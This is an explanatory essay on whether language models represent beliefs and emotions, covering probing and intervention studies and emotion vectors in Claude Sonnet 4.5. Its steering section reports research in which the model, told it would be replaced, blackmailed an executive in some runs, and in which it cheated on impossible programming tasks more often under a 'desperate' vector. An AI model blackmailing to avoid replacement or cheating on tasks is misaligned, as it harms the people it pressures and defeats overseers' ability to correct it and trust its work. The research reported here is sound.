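He knew the list would be absurdly long, and discussed an estimate of 10^1500 conversations. But he was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible. Someone who only wants reasonable certainty can ask whether anyone could build it.

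### Why the table cannot exist

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that the judge in a Turing test can infer from a sample of conversations that a machine has a general ability. The judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the judge picks conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. Shieber calculates that a machine that could handle less than half of all possible conversations would do this well at most about once in 500 attempts with a sample of 100 conversations, and at most about once in 10^27 attempts with a sample of 1,000.

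A table with that ability would be impossibly large. English text is fairly predictable, so each character adds on average only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. That still allows roughly 2^500, or 10^150, different passages of 500 characters, each taking about half a minute to say aloud. The observable universe contains some 10^80 atoms, so if every atom stored one entry, the table would cover one passage in 10^70. Shieber allows for denser storage, up to 10^200 bits, and finds that a conversation of about 670 characters would still be too long for the table.

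Real models are tiny by comparison. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 10^12 bits. Even at one bit per entry, a table of that size could only cover messages up to about 40 characters long, the length of "Why is Ruth upset with her sister today?"

This rules out a complete table, but a partial one can work well if the questions are predictable. A machine needs very little storage to memorise the answers to a published benchmark. Shieber points out that someone reading the transcript of an impressive conversation can't tell whether the questioner stuck to topics the machine was known to handle.

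The argument also doesn't rule out shortcuts that take up little space. A program could answer any number of false-belief stories using the one-line rule "people look for things where they last left them." Block himself suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program picked out the word "father" and returned a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

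Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and accepts that another argument against the test might succeed. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, better conversations might be enough to reveal this. But researchers can also look for shortcuts inside a language model.

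### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and a series of layers revises them based on the earlier text. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier, later layers may remove the animal meaning.

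A probe is a simple classifier that extracts a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity. Researchers run the model on many stories, label each story by, for example, whether the main character's belief is true, and train the probe to predict the label from that activity. They then test the probe on new stories.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports doing this with false-belief stories and two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Suppose that Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard and someone moves it to the green one while he is out. In stories like this, the probes could recover both the character's belief and that of a reader who knows everything. This shows that the models' activity keeps the character's belief separate from the facts. It is not evidence that the models have a sense of self, because the "self" in the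 title is the all-knowing reader. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, other researchers found that such representations become more reliable in larger models and after training to follow instructions.

However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information by changing the activity and checking how the answer changes. If the model doesn't use its representation of Maxi's belief, changing that representation should not affect the answer. If the answer does change, it also has to match the altered belief, because almost any damage to a model will make some of its answers worse.

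*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports that intervening on the representations in the earlier study substantially changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. *Mechanist* (2026) adds evidence about how such abilities arise. It identifies "belief heads" in the small open model Pythia-1B, which are among the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. During training, the model's abilities to reason about beliefs changed in step with how much disabling these heads affected it.

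### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash and colleagues went further and worked out how a model gets from the story to the answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when the question is what Bob believes it contains.

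In the proposed mechanism, the model marks each person, container and drink as first or second as it processes the story. It attaches the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same marks to the end of the text, where its answer will begin. It matches the two sets of marks to determine that the answer is the second drink, then looks back again to retrieve that drink's name.

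To test this, the researchers ran the model on another story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They copied the activity at the last token of this run into the same place in the original run, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the activity contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer".

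The proposed mechanism predicts the answer "beer", even though it is wrong for both stories. In those middle layers, the activity from the second story represents "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer. The researchers saw this effect consistently across 80 such cases. Merely recognising a familiar kind of story would not explain why the model answers "beer".

They then added a sentence saying that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know about the coffee. Copying the model's activity from this story into one where he can't see her changed the answer about Bob from "unknown" to Carla's drink. This worked when the researchers copied the activity for the added sentence alone in layers 10 to 23, or for the question and answer alone after layer 31. Between those layers they had to copy both, as one would expect if the two halves of a ticket had to match.

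This is good evidence that the model follows a general procedure on these stories. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and on stories from another dataset. But much of the procedure only tracks details of the story, which requires no concept of belief. When neither character can see the other, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?"

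The sentence about what Bob can see brings the model closer to reasoning about minds, but it states the kind of fact that GPT-4 often failed to infer in the stories about transparent bags. The researchers also analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain its correct answers but provide little evidence about its mistakes.

### Longer stories

A mechanism that works for two people may not work for ten. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine models keep track of which things belong together, for example that Ann loves pie. Earlier research had found that in short lists, models retrieve "Ann" by her position. The new study found that this method becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, so the models also find "Ann" through the word "pie" and through a more direct pointer to her. A formula combining all three methods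 matched the models' next-word predictions with 95% agreement. A model reading about a quarrel among ten relatives may therefore use a mixture of methods that the story of Bob and Carla would not reveal.

Tests with harder questions also need to control for shortcuts. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examines Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks the keys are. If Ann is right about what Ben thinks, a model can answer correctly by reporting Ben's belief and ignoring Ann's. The paper separates these questions from ones that can't be answered with such a shortcut.

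It also uses an intervention that stops the model from using one paragraph while it answers. The paragraph counts as critical if the probability of the model's original answer falls by more than about 63%. A model that follows Ann's beliefs should depend on the paragraph that determines what she thinks.

A more general problem is that researchers have to translate between a model's numbers and terms like "the first drink". With a complicated enough codebook, someone could decode a shopping list into a love letter. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, so finding a match without such a limit shows nothing about the network.

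Prakash and colleagues' evidence is much less open to this objection, because they copied whole sets of numbers or simple parts of them. But it still relies on the assumption that models store information in a simple way, much like the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example needed.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Understanding people also requires some grasp of emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "proud" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which gave a list of numbers called an emotion vector. Researchers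 can use the vector as a probe, to measure how strongly the same pattern appears when the model processes new text. They can also add it to the model's activity and see what changes, a method called steering.

The stories were full of emotional language, so a vector might just respond to emotional words. To check, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than for 1,000. The cheerful wording stayed the same, so the vector must have been responding to the danger. But the person in the message isn't terrified, so this shows that the model recognised an alarming situation, not that it recognised how she felt.

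Another message is closer to the example of the widow who hums. Someone married for ten years is planning a big anniversary party with friends and live music. In one version the writer says things have been really good lately, and in the other, really hard. The description of the party is identical in both, but the "happy" vector was much more active in the good version just before the model's reply, so the model had evidently taken the state of the marriage into account.

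The model also represents different people's feelings separately. When a text says that one friend is calm and another is upset, a later mention of the calm friend reactivates the pattern for calm, while the pattern for upset stays low. The researchers found no pattern that stays active for as long as a character has the emotion. The model seems to look the emotion up again when it becomes relevant, much as it looks up Carla's coffee.

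The researchers did try to find a lasting pattern, and their attempt shows how a probe can mislead. They trained one on conversations in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. When characters hid their emotions, the probe identified the right one from fifteen options 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The shortcut was probably in the probe rather than the model, because the probe had likely learned quirks of the training conversations.

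### What steering shows

The steering experiments are better evidence that the vectors affect the model's behavior. In one, the model is given the role of an AI assistant at a company. Emails in the scenario show that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

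Some other effects were psychologically subtle. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it less common, because the assistant exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Both the "happy" and "sad" vectors reduced blackmail, so a good or bad mood alone doesn't explain the results.

The experiments suggest that the model's concept of desperation includes what desperate people tend to do, which is part of understanding them. However, the experiments changed how the model's own character behaved and didn't test whether the model could predict what a desperate stranger would do. The researchers found that the same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, which makes it plausible that the model uses them for other people too. They did not address the separate question of whether the model feels anything.

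Looking inside the model also revealed an influence on its behavior that was not clear from its text. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, changing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example where the model cheated, its writing showed no clear sign of desperation.

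The mere existence of emotion vectors is much weaker evidence. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed models' behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The smallest model is hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3-70B, and nobody would trust it to explain people's behaviour. If models that understand people and models that don't both have such vectors, the likelihood ratio for finding them is close to 1.

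The arrangement of the emotion vectors also adds little evidence that the model understands emotions. In Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension on which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by this, and expect that a much simpler analysis of the words alone might find a similar pattern.

### From an emotion to a reason

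A vector for "hurt" might well become active when a model reads about the nurse who is hurt after losing a promotion to her friend. But the same vector could be active for a nurse who is hurt because her friend applied without telling her. Hearing how the panel really decided might persuade the first nurse to stay, but it wouldn't help the second, who needs to talk to her friend. To understand either nurse, the model has to connect her hurt to what she believes and wants.

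The methods used on Bob and Carla could test this. Researchers would write pairs of stories that differ only in the nurse's reason for being hurt, then copy the model's internal activity for that reason from one story into the other. If the model uses the reason, it should still describe her as hurt but change its prediction of what would make her stay. Researchers would also need pairs that give the same reason in different words, where the prediction should not change. Neither the belief-tracking study nor the work on emotion vectors included such a test.

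Testing for these representations would be easiest on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. For most of the strongest models, only the developer and those it gives access can examine the internal activity, so everyone else has to rely on the developer's account or go back to judging the model's answers.
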